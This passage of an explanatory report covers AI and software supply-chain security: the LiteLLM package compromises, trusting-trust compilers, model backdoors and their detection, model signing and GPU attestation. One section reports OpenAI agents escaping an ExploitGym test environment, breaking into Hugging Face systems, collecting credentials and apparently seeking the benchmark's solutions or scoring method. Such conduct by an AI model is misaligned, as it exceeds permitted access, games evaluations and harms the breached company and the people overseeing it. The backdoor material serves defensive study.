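20,000,000 / 10,080 × 40 ≈ 79,000

installs of all versions together. For LiteLLM's figure to be right, traffic that morning must have been at least half as heavy again as usual, with everybody taking the newest version. Over PyPI's longer period, normal traffic would be roughly 258,000 installs, and 119,000 is 46% of that. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs took whatever version was newest.

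Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims, because one company's automated systems may install the same package hundreds of times a day. In August the security firm CloudSEK estimated that the attack had potentially exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 build pipelines, according to CPO Magazine's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Affects Over 2,500 Organizations*. SOCRadar describes the 434,000 as captured files, not pipelines, and its own analysis covers 2,188 organisations because some records contained nothing to identify their owner.

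For 2,085 of those 2,188 organisations (95%), the thieves had collected material before 24 March, the day the false LiteLLM was released. The earliest record dates from 18 minutes after the release of the false version of Trivy, a scanner. Most of these organisations were therefore first exposed through Trivy. The headlines used the total for the whole five-day campaign as the number of organisations affected by the LiteLLM compromise, its best-known episode.

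Analysts compiled even the smaller list by matching captured files to organisations through machine names and email domains, so an entry doesn't confirm a break-in. Volkswagen appears with 2,242 pipeline runs and no captured secrets, and Krungthai Bank of Thailand with 614 secrets, but SOCRadar treats neither entry as proof that anyone used a stolen credential. CloudSEK found no sign of the data on criminal markets, while SOCRadar saw a broker offering them on Telegram. SOCRadar does report, however, that the EU's cybersecurity service, CERT-EU, has high confidence that the Trivy stage led to the theft of about 92 gigabytes from a European Commission cloud account.

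### Valid signatures on a malicious release

PyPI accepted the attackers' versions because the upload token was genuine. The hashes that PyPI publishes for every file also matched, since they were computed from the files the attackers had uploaded. A digital signature would have helped only if LiteLLM had kept its secret key where the attackers couldn't reach it, because anyone with the key can make a signature that passes the user's check.

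After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments and began signing the ready-to-run copies of its software. But on 21 October 2026 that pipeline, in LiteLLM's words, "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), by the company's security director and an engineer, reconstructs the attack. On 27 May, a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool went into a public repository. Staff soon removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool, found a token that gave full control over LiteLLM's code, and then stole two engineers' tokens.

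A release normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in the office. That week, LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to get repairs out faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker pointed the pipeline at a malicious repository, started the release as one engineer and approved it as another. Jensen and Wang add that the attacker could have removed the approval rule, but probably used two identities to attract less attention.

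The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, as Martin reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (2026). In November, LiteLLM switched to signatures that need no stored key, so there is no signing key to steal. This change wouldn't have stopped the October attacker, who had the pipeline do the signing.

### Testing the defences

The two attacks make a useful pair, because the March attackers went around LiteLLM's pipeline and the October attacker went through it.

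| Defence | March: direct upload with a stolen token | October: release through the project's own pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Install only an exact version with a known hash | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
| Wait three days before installing anything new | Keeps it out | Keeps it out |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Make it harder | No effect |
| Attestation naming the pipeline that published | Exposes it, if users insist on one | No effect |
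| Rebuild from the public code and compare | Exposes it | Exposes it |
| Bill of materials | Finds affected systems afterwards | Finds affected systems afterwards |

Programmers *pin* a component when they tell the installer to accept only one version. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run copy pinned its components, and the March attack didn't affect it. The pin should include a hash of the code, because a version label can be changed to point to different code. On 19 March, TeamPCP redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a widely used Trivy component to malicious code, so people who asked for the same label as the day before received the malicious code instead.

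Pinning also keeps out security fixes until somebody updates the pin, and that person may pick a bad version. PyPI therefore recommends a waiting period for new versions, for example three days, with exceptions for urgent fixes. Both false releases of LiteLLM were off the index within hours. Waiting would achieve little, however, unless someone else examined new versions during that period.

PyPI recommends that publishers replace long-lived tokens with short-lived ones that the pipeline requests for each release. A stolen token then has to be used almost at once. Malicious code running inside the pipeline at the right moment could still do that, so a scanner like Trivy should run where it can't request a token. This system also lets PyPI attach an attestation that identifies the pipeline behind a release. The March versions would have lacked one, but LiteLLM adopted the system only afterwards,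 so its users could not yet require attestations. In October, an attestation would have correctly named LiteLLM's pipeline. If it had also listed where the pipeline had fetched its code, someone could have found the unfamiliar address by comparing it with the right one.

A *bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of a program's components, with the version and preferably the hash of each. It doesn't prevent a compromise, but it shortens the search afterwards. A bank that keeps an up-to-date list for every system can search the lists for "litellm 1.82.8" and know within minutes where it ran. Without them, it has to ask each team, and some teams will wrongly answer no, because LiteLLM often arrives inside other AI tools. Speed matters because in October, thieves were testing stolen cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. The bank also has to replace every credential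 that an affected machine could reach, since removing the package doesn't recover stolen credentials.

That search would have missed the larger part of the campaign, because a list of the components in a finished fraud detector leaves out the tools used to build it, such as Trivy. The bank would also need records of what ran on its build machines, many of which exist for only a few minutes.

Two common formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI, where an entry can name the datasets and settings behind a model. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) reports that few organisations use them so far, and cites a survey in which only about half of the respondents were familiar with bills of materials even for ordinary software.

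### Thompson's compiler

Comparing the packages with the public code would have exposed both false releases. After the March attack, LiteLLM made this comparison for its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, and all of them matched. But anyone who rebuilds a program relies on the compiler. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the 1984 Turing Award lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, showed that reading source code can't establish whether a compiler is trustworthy.

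A compiler is itself a program, and its developers usually compile each new version with the previous one. Suppose one of them adds a few lines that detect when the compiler is compiling the computer's login program and insert a secret password into it. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code will notice these lines. To hide them, the developer adds more lines, which detect when the compiler is compiling a new version of itself and insert both sets of lines. The developer compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes all the added lines from the source code.

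The compiler's source code is now clean, but when anyone compiles it, the installed compiler recognises it and puts the deleted lines back into the new compiler. The login program's source code has been clean all along, yet every copy still accepts the secret password. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code, and he noted that the same trick could be hidden even lower down, in a processor's built-in instructions.

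Machine learning adds another compiler, which turns a trained model into a program for a car's chip. It merges some steps and often rounds numbers differently, so the car doesn't usually run the model in the form its developers tested. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a doctored compiler can insert a backdoor during this conversion. Inspecting the training data and weights beforehand can't reveal the backdoor, because it isn't there yet.

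In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), Chen, Peng and colleagues built models that behaved normally until they were compiled. The compiler was ordinary and unaltered, but the small numerical changes it made switched on a backdoor in the model. Verifying that the compiler was genuine would not have prevented this, so a buyer has to test the compiled model as well as the original.

### Rebuilding with a second compiler

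Reproducible builds let organisations check a program by building it on their own machines and comparing hashes. If three organisations do this, an attacker has to corrupt all three machines to go unnoticed. Thompson's trick defeats this check if they all use the same doctored compiler, because they will all get the same doctored program.

David A. Wheeler worked out a reply, which he set out fully in a 2009 dissertation under the name *diverse double-compiling*. Write C(S) for the program that compiler C makes from code S. Let A be the suspect compiler and S its published code, so that A(S) = A: the compiler reproduces itself. The tester takes an unrelated compiler T and computes

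X = T(S), then Y = X(S)

X won't be bit-for-bit identical to A, because T translates code in its own way. But if A hasn't been tampered with, X and A do the same job, since both come from S. They must then produce identical output when they compile S, so Y = A. If A contains Thompson's trick, Y won't contain it, so Y and A will differ.

The test works only if compiling the same code always gives the same result, and if T doesn't contain a matching trick. It shows only that A corresponds to S, so someone still has to read S for malicious code. Other engineers have worked on making the root of trust smaller. Since 2023, the Guix project has been able to build its software collection from an initial program of 357 bytes, small enough for a person to check by hand, although the builders still rely on the operating system and processor underneath.

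Code that runs a model can be reproducible in the same way as other software. Training is much harder to repeat exactly, partly because computers round numbers. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and the same happens if it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Some number formats commonly used for training are about this coarse. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run. Every training step builds on the last, so small differences grow.

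Many training runs will repeat exactly if developers fix the order of operations, the random numbers, the software versions and the type of chip. This usually slows training, but checking only that a second model is about as accurate as the first would not rule out a backdoor.

Watching the training once takes less computation than repeating it. Vandendriessche and colleagues built a prototype platform that trains models for developers. It hashes the dataset, starting model, settings and results, and signs a bill of materials covering them all. Developers can't run any other code on the platform, which prevents tampering but limits them to a few approved kinds of training. A buyer can later detect a swapped file without taking the developer's word for it, but has to trust the platform's operator and software. The prototype uses Trivy to check that software for known flaws.

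## The Hugging Face break-in and the signing of models

Few companies train a model from scratch. The maker of a passport gate is more likely to start with one from a *model hub*, a website where developers publish models and datasets for others to download. The best known is the Hugging Face Hub, run by the company Hugging Face, which says it is building the largest open-source collection of models, datasets and demonstrations.

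A fault at a hub spreads because people build on the models they download from it. One company may fine-tune a published model on passport photographs, another may compress that version to fit a cheaper chip, and an airport may then buy a gate that runs it. Many automated systems also download a model by name each time they start, without anyone checking it. Someone who replaced one popular file could therefore affect many organisations that have never visited the hub.

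### What OpenAI's agents reached

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's production systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the agents were its own. It had been using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced their usual refusals for the test. The agents escaped the test environment and used a poorly secured machine elsewhere on the internet as a base.

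Hugging Face later published a technical timeline, whose summary appears in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The recovered actions date from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face believes the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

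The agents got in through a dataset that made Hugging Face's data-processing machines run the agents' code. From there they collected credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a commentary on the companies' reports, adds that they reached an internal database, a few source-code repositories and a stored secret containing 136 keys. They obtained both read and write permissions. Hugging Face says the only customer content they opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a link to the benchmark.

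Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and says it verified that its software packages were clean. These findings come mostly from the company's own investigation. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside machine the agents had used as a base, and matched them with its platform's records. This gave it about 17,600 actions to study. It used an AI model, GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the encrypted material. Outside forensic specialists helped, and OpenAI said it was working with the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of events.

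This is better evidence than usual, because victims of a break-in rarely get to read the intruder's logs. The agents also seem to have been careful. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. The investigators found no evidence of tampering, but they could examine only the actions they recovered, so they can't rule it out.

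### What a downloader could check alone

Suppose an engineer at the gate's maker downloaded a face-matching model on Sunday 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The hash on the hub's website would do little to show whether the file was genuine, because an intruder who controlled the hub could have replaced both.

An older copy would help more. If a colleague had downloaded the same version in June, matching hashes would show that nobody had changed it since. The developer might also have published the hash on a separate website. If the model first appeared on the hub that weekend and the developer published nothing elsewhere, anyone checking it would have only Hugging Face's word to rely on.

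If the developer signs a model before uploading it, the engineer who downloads it depends much less on the distributor. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), states that signing "completely" eliminates the risk that a malicious or compromised distributor alters the model. This is true only if a source other than the distributor tells the engineer whose signature to expect.

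### Signing a model with three files

A model usually comes as several files. Besides the weights, there may be settings, instructions for preparing the input, and a *tokenizer*, which splits text into tokens. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine an old settings file with new weights, and every signature would still be valid. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a format for signing all the files together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

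The developer's computer hashes each of the model's files. It then writes a *manifest*, a list of the file names and their hashes, in a standard layout so that the same list always produces the same bytes, and signs it. The manifest and signature go into a small separate file that is distributed with the model, so signing doesn't change the model.

The user's computer checks who signed the manifest and whether the signature is valid. It then hashes the files on its own disk and compares each hash with the manifest. The model passes only if every check succeeds.

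In this toy model for the passport gate, each file contains a single digit. The third file sets the threshold in tenths, so 6 means 0.6. After the developer signed the manifest, an intruder changed this digit to 2. The hashes are the first eight characters of the real SHA-256 values.

| File | Signed contents | Hash in the manifest | Delivered contents | Hash the user computes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
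| Weights | 1 | 6b86b273 | 1 | 6b86b273 |
| Image size | 3 | 4e074085 | 3 | 4e074085 |
| Threshold | 6 | e7f6c011 | 2 | d4735e3a |

The third line doesn't match, so the check fails, and the user can see which file to blame.

The intruder could try to hide this by writing d4735e3a into the manifest, but that changes the manifest's hash. In the toy signature scheme from earlier, with the public numbers 33 and 3, suppose that the original manifest hashes to 4 and has the signature 16, and that the altered manifest hashes to 5. The user's computer raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4 instead of 5, so it rejects the manifest. The signature that would work is 14, but calculating it requires the developer's secret number, 7.

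The intruder can still sign the altered manifest with a different key. All three hashes will then match and the signature will be valid, but it will belong to the wrong person. CoSAI therefore tells users to check the signer's identity against their own list of acceptable signers before they check the model's integrity.

An extra file that the manifest doesn't list is dangerous too, because it could be a program that the user runs by mistake. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions tell users to make sure, before they check one of its Granite models, that nobody has added, removed or modified any files.

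### The fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter appeared on Hugging Face. It imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its description almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run one of two small programs after downloading. On Windows computers, these programs fetched software that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

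HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how the repository reached the top of the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated both numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The number of real victims is unknown, and the download count is better evidence of how easily attackers can fake popularity, which many people rely on instead of checking who made something.

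A function called "_verify_checksum_integrity" switched off the security check on the internet connection and then downloaded the malicious command. To a user who glanced through the code, the function would have looked like an integrity check.

A genuine integrity check wouldn't have helped either, because the hashes would have matched, as they did for the false LiteLLM packages. The attackers could also have signed the repository with their own key. A check that required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the fake, provided that OpenAI signed the real model and the user knew which identity to require. The user would also have had to run the check before opening anything in the download.

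### Who signs models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025, which makes NGC the first major hub with signed models. IBM signs its Granite models but calls signing "an experimental feature". OpenSSF has worked on a signing prototype for Kaggle, another hub. No public count of signed models seems to exist as of late 2026, but these examples suggest that signing is still far from routine.

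Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate from the same NVIDIA catalogue service. An intruder in control of that service could replace all three with a matching set, and the signature check would still pass. It would be safer to obtain the certificate once, confirm it by another route and keep it.

The signer need not be the developer, either. NVIDIA shows a signed copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them, so its signature can show that NVIDIA released this copy but not that the weights are the ones Meta produced. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication. It also recommends a second signature at publication.

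Developers who sign with a long-lived key have to guard it for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes an alternative that uses its free signing service. The developer or training system logs in to prove its identity, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate are then recorded in a public log. Users can still check the signature after the certificate expires, because the log shows that the signing took place. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can spot the entry if somebody is monitoring the log.

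OpenSSF has proposed that hubs make signing almost automatic. The hub would confirm the uploader's identity, obtain the short-lived certificate, sign the model and display its status. More developers would probably sign if they didn't have to do anything. But the hub would then vouch for the identity of everyone who uses it, so an intruder who took over its login system might obtain valid signatures in other people's names. After an intrusion like the one in July, users would again depend on the hub's own investigation, though they could also consult the public log.

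In June 2026, Hugging Face (2026) began letting automated systems publish models without a stored access token, as PyPI already did for software. This controls who can upload a model, but a downloader still needs a signature to check the model independently of the hub.

### The cost of checking

Signing a manifest takes a fraction of a second. Most of the time goes into hashing the weights. In Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, the example is GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019 with about 1.6 billion weights. An ordinary processor needs up to 26 seconds to hash it, depending on the method. If each weight takes four bytes, that is 6.4 gigabytes. The Llama model in NVIDIA's example is 131 gigabytes, so at the same speed it would take

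131 / 6.4 × 26 ≈ 530 seconds

or about nine minutes. This is a small price for checking a download once. It is more of a burden for a company that starts hundreds of copies a day and wants to check each of them. Gan and Ghodsi argue for checking every time, because insiders can alter a stored model after it has passed the first check. They cite an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

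Much of the delay comes from the standard way of hashing, which processes blocks one at a time because each step needs the previous result. Gan and Ghodsi use methods that let a graphics processor work on many blocks at once. In one of them, the *Merkle tree*, the processor hashes each block separately, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. With eight blocks, this takes four rounds instead of eight sequential steps. Their system hashes models up to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor they compared it with. It also checks the weights in the memory from which the model will run, which leaves less opportunity to change them afterwards. The design assumes that the user's own machine is secure.

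### Records that reach back into training

A signed manifest covers only the finished files. To learn how a developer made them, a user needs attestations about the training. CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a model has a certain hash, that a certain process made it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a score on a test. A named party signs each claim, so if one turns out to be false, users know which signer to stop trusting.

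Users can enforce their requirements with an *admission gate*, a program that refuses to load a model unless its attestations satisfy a written policy. For the passport gate, the policy might accept only two named developers and require a dataset whose hash is on an approved list. It might also ban certain file formats, such as CoSAI's example of pickle, a Python format that can run hidden code when someone opens the file. The admission gate can apply these rules in seconds, but it can't verify that the signer told the truth.

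AIBoMGen, the prototype training platform from the previous section, gives developers less opportunity to lie because it records training as it happens. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that tools which produce a record after publication, from whatever the developer wrote, can't detect a swapped dataset or an unreported step. AIBoMGen also records the software and computing resources used in each run. The researchers report that the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and slowed training negligibly.

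The platform allows only classification (sorting inputs into categories) and regression (predicting numbers), on tables and images. The researchers suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. Other projects let developers run their own code and rely on special hardware for attestation.

### Proving the training without showing the data

A bank may want to prove that it fine-tuned a fraud model on an approved dataset, but it can't show its customers' payments to outsiders. It could in principle use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a calculation that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else.

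The bank first publishes a *commitment* to the data and another to the starting weights. A commitment hides its contents and prevents the bank from changing them later. The bank then trains the model and produces a proof that each change to the weights followed from the committed data by the agreed rule. Anybody can check the proof without trusting the bank or the operator of a training platform.

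In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested their method on a network with 10 million weights that learned from 16 examples at a time. Each proof took up 1.63 megabytes, and a verifier could check it in 130 milliseconds, however long the training had lasted. But producing it took 15 minutes for every update of the weights. At that rate, proving a modest fine-tuning run of 1,000 updates would take 250 hours, or more than ten days, for a network less than a hundredth the size of GPT2-XL.

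Proving fine-tuning is more realistic than proving full training, since fine-tuning needs far fewer updates and often leaves most of the weights unchanged. Even if the proof took little computation, it would show only that the bank followed the stated procedure with the committed data. The proof would be just as valid if a criminal had planted misleading payments among the records.

### The 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors

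A dishonest developer can sign a model that contains a backdoor. The user will know who made the model and that nobody has changed it since, but will have to examine it to find the backdoor. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any practical examination.

Suppose that a bank hires a firm to train a model that approves or refuses loans. An honest firm would deliver a model h, which gives the decision h(x) for an application x. The dishonest firm delivers h′ instead:

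h′(x) = the opposite of h(x), if x contains a valid signature made with the firm's secret key

h′(x) = h(x), otherwise

The signature acts as the trigger. It is a few hundred bits long, and the firm can hide it in details of the application that hardly matter. For example, the firm can store it in a scanned photograph by changing the last bit of some pixels' brightness, which is invisible to the eye. The model contains the public key, so it can verify a signature, but only the firm can make one. For a fee, the firm can alter any applicant's file so that the bank approves the loan.

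The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, as banks do for their payments. It also assumes that the tester can't look inside the model and can submit only as many applications as a realistic computer could handle. To notice a difference between h and h′, the tester has to submit an application with a valid signature. Doing so without the secret key would mean forging a signature, which the first assumption rules out.

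Suppose each random application has a 1 in 2^128 chance of containing a valid signature. A tester who tried a billion applications a second for the age of the universe would have roughly a one in a trillion chance of finding the backdoor.

A bank that has the weights could look for the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction, which stays hidden even from someone with the complete model and its training data. It applies to random Fourier features, an older and simpler learning method in which a computer draws the first layer's weights at random and training adjusts only the last layer. The dishonest firm draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, with a secret pattern along one direction, and can then change the output by nudging an input in that direction. To detect this, anyone else would have to distinguish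 the patterned weights from ordinary random ones, which is as hard as a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve.

In this construction, the data are clean and the training follows the published method exactly, but the developer plants a backdoor by choosing the numbers that are supposed to be random. A training attestation or zero-knowledge proof would therefore miss the backdoor unless it also showed that the developer couldn't choose those numbers. One remedy is for the developer and the customer to generate them together.

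The theorem rules out a general test that takes any model and certifies it free of backdoors, but it doesn't mean that every backdoor is undetectable. The result for visible weights covers simple networks and doesn't automatically extend to the deep networks in cars and passport gates. The version with the hidden signature works only if every digit of the input arrives unchanged. A bank that resized or slightly blurred every uploaded picture would probably destroy a trigger hidden in the last digits, although an attacker who expected this could look for a way to hide the trigger that survives such changes.

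It may still be possible to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explored this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024). In the simplest case, the correct answer h(x) is a weighted sum of the inputs x, so h(x) = h(x + r) − h(r) for any r. The user picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. The model never receives x, and the random r scrambles any trigger hidden in x. The method depends on the task having this kind of mathematical structure, which face recognition is not known to have.

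### Backdoor scanning in 2026

Many model scanners look for malicious code in the files. They can catch a pickle file that runs a program, or a script like the one in the fake OpenAI repository. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, so finding it requires a different kind of search.

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known method for scanning models that sort pictures into categories. In a model that reads road signs, for example, the scanner looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign every picture to one type of sign, and repeats the search for each type. If most types need a patch of several hundred pixels but "speed limit 80" needs only 20, the small patch is probably a trigger. An attacker can avoid detection by using a trigger that covers the whole picture or varies from one picture to the next. The method also needs categories,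 so it can't be applied directly to a face-matching model, which produces a list of numbers for each face.

Language models need another approach because almost any phrase could be a trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a scanner that relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner prompts a model to reproduce pieces of its training data, collects phrases that keep recurring, and tests whether any of them changes the model's internal activity and output in the way that triggers typically do. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of backdoored model without prior knowledge of the triggers or their effects.

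The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers of an online service can't use it. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, such as a particular sentence. A backdoor that makes a model write subtly insecure code is harder to recognise, because there are many ways to write such code. Poisoned training data that looks harmless, such as the number lists that taught a model to answer in German, might also give the scanner little to find, even if the model reproduced it word for word.

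A clean scan is therefore useful evidence that no stranger has poisoned the public data with a simple trigger. It is much weaker evidence that the developer hasn't planted a backdoor, because the developer can run the same scanner before release and adjust the backdoor until the scanner finds nothing. An airport worried about its supplier could require two models from unrelated developers to agree before the gate opens, so that an impostor would need a trigger for both. But the gate would then also turn away genuine travellers whenever either model failed to recognise them.

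## Attested AI chips and trust in infrastructure

A bank can check a signed model before loading it, but the check gives little assurance if somebody else controls the machine that runs it. Many banks and ministries rent machines from cloud providers. The provider runs a *hypervisor*, a program that divides one physical computer into several *virtual machines* for different customers and can normally read and alter the memory of each one. A dishonest administrator, or an intruder with the same access, could copy the bank's customer records or lower the threshold of its fraud detector. They could also make the machine report that a model's hash matched when it didn't.

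*Confidential computing* is meant to take this power away from the provider. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key the hypervisor never receives, and it stops the hypervisor from tampering with that memory. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that under this arrangement one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

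The bank needs *remote attestation* as well as encryption, because a provider could start an ordinary virtual machine and tell the bank it was a protected one. In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about what its machine is running, and a computer elsewhere checks the statement.

### Measuring a machine as it starts

A computer starts in stages, with each program loading the next. In a measured start-up, each program also hashes the next one before running it, and this hash is called a *measurement*. The chip keeps a running value that software can't set directly. Software can only extend it, by this rule:

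new value = hash(old value joined to new measurement)

In a toy version, the running value has two digits and starts at 00, and each measurement has one digit. The hash joins the running value and the measurement into one number, squares it, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The genuine driver (the program that operates the AI chip) has the measurement 8, but somebody has replaced it with a driver whose measurement is 6.

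| Program loaded | With the genuine driver | With the changed driver |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware, measurement 3 | 003 gives 09 | 003 gives 09 |
| Operating system, measurement 5 | 095 gives 04 | 095 gives 04 |
| Driver, measurement 8 or 6 | 048 gives 73 | 046 gives 79 |
| Model server, measurement 2 | 732 gives 93 | 792 gives 62 |

For the genuine driver, the calculation is 48 squared, or 2,304, which leaves a remainder of 73. The model server is the same in both columns, but its measurement is combined with a different old value, so the final values differ.

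The operating system measures the driver before running it, so the changed driver cannot interfere with its own measurement. It also cannot write 93 back, because software can only extend the value. An attacker could restore 93 under the toy hash by loading one more program with the measurement 6, since 626 gives 93, but finding such a program would be impractical with SHA-256.

The bank's computer sends the machine a random number. The chip puts this number, the final value and its firmware version into a report, and signs the report with a key that the provider's software can't read. Because the number is new each time, the provider can't reuse an old report. If the report passes, the bank sends the key that decrypts its model and data, which the provider can't read until then.

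Real designs differ in detail. AMD's chip measures the virtual machine's initial memory, while NVIDIA's report for an AI chip contains 64 measurement records.

### Who decides whether the report is good

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, names the roles in this exchange in *RFC 9334*. The rented machine is the Attester, and its signed report is Evidence. A Verifier checks the Evidence against a written policy and passes the result to the Relying Party, here the bank system that holds the decryption key. One example in the document is a bank system that refuses to transact with another system unless the other system is known to be in a good state.

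Besides the report, the Verifier needs Endorsements and Reference Values from parties it trusts, according to a draft summarised in IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*. An Endorsement might be the chip maker's certificate for the key that signed the report. A Reference Value is the measurement a good machine should have, such as 93 in the toy version.

A bank can work out some reference values itself. The public tool *sev-snp-measure*, cited in the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), computes the measurement that an AMD machine should report, so the bank doesn't have to rely on anyone else for its own virtual machine's reference values. But it usually can't inspect the chip maker's firmware, so it has to rely on the maker for the firmware's values. It should also avoid letting the cloud provider run the Verifier, since the provider could then approve its own machines.

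### From the processor to the AI chip

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), so protecting the main processor covers only part of the computation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how NVIDIA extends this protection to its H100 GPU.

NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, a small permanent program checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware, and each piece then checks the signature on the next. The GPU then combines its secret with measurements of the firmware to derive the key that signs its reports.

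A verifier inside the customer's protected virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates from that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root because a doctored driver might supply a false one. It checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has withdrawn any of the certificates, then fetches lists of good measurements from another NVIDIA service and compares them with the GPU's report. If everything matches, the customer can let the GPU start work. The processor and GPU encrypt the data that pass between them, so someone watching the connection can't read the bank's payments.

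NVIDIA makes the chip, installs its key, signs its firmware, publishes the correct measurements and decides which certificates remain valid. A customer who accepts the chip's attestation report therefore accepts NVIDIA as a root of trust, alongside Intel or AMD for the processor.

Outsiders find it hard to judge whether NVIDIA deserves this trust because most of the design is secret. Gu and colleagues had to infer much of it from patents and from traffic they intercepted. They found that the system encrypted the contents of commands to the GPU but left some of the accompanying information readable and alterable. An attacker who controlled the host computer could follow the command activity and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the exposed information too.

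The chip's generation also matters. The H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or its direct links to other GPUs, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), but the B100 generation encrypts both.

### What a valid report proves

If the keys are still secret, a valid report shows that a particular kind of chip started particular code at about the time of the request. That is far more than a customer of an ordinary cloud service can check. The airport in the earlier example could confirm that its rented servers were running the face-matching program that passed its tests.

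The attestation report doesn't show that the code is right. A poisoned fraud detector has the same measurement every time it starts, and the Verifier will accept it if the bank has approved that version. Measurements taken at start-up also stay the same if an attacker later takes over the running program through a flaw.

Attestation also does not provide evidence that the chip maker is honest. The maker, or a thief who stole its signing key, could certify a key that belongs to software imitating a chip, and every check in the chain would still succeed.

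Finally, even perfect attestation does not guarantee that a bank's service will stay available. Gu and colleagues note that availability is outside the design's aims, because anyone who controls the host computer can stop the work. A supplier or government can also withdraw the service.

### The cost in speed

Confidential computing now has low enough performance overhead for many uses. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same work with protection on and off, on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid are both from Confidential.ai, a company in this field.

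| Work on the B200 server | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Running a language model, well configured | about 1% to 3% |
| Running a language model with standard software settings | 30% to 40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10% to 13% |

Protection hardly slows the GPU's own calculations. The slowdown occurs when encrypted commands and data pass between chips. A single command from the processor to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. In an artificial test that sent every command separately, protection made each step 2.4 times as long, but when the researchers bundled the commands into one package, protection added only about 4% to the time.

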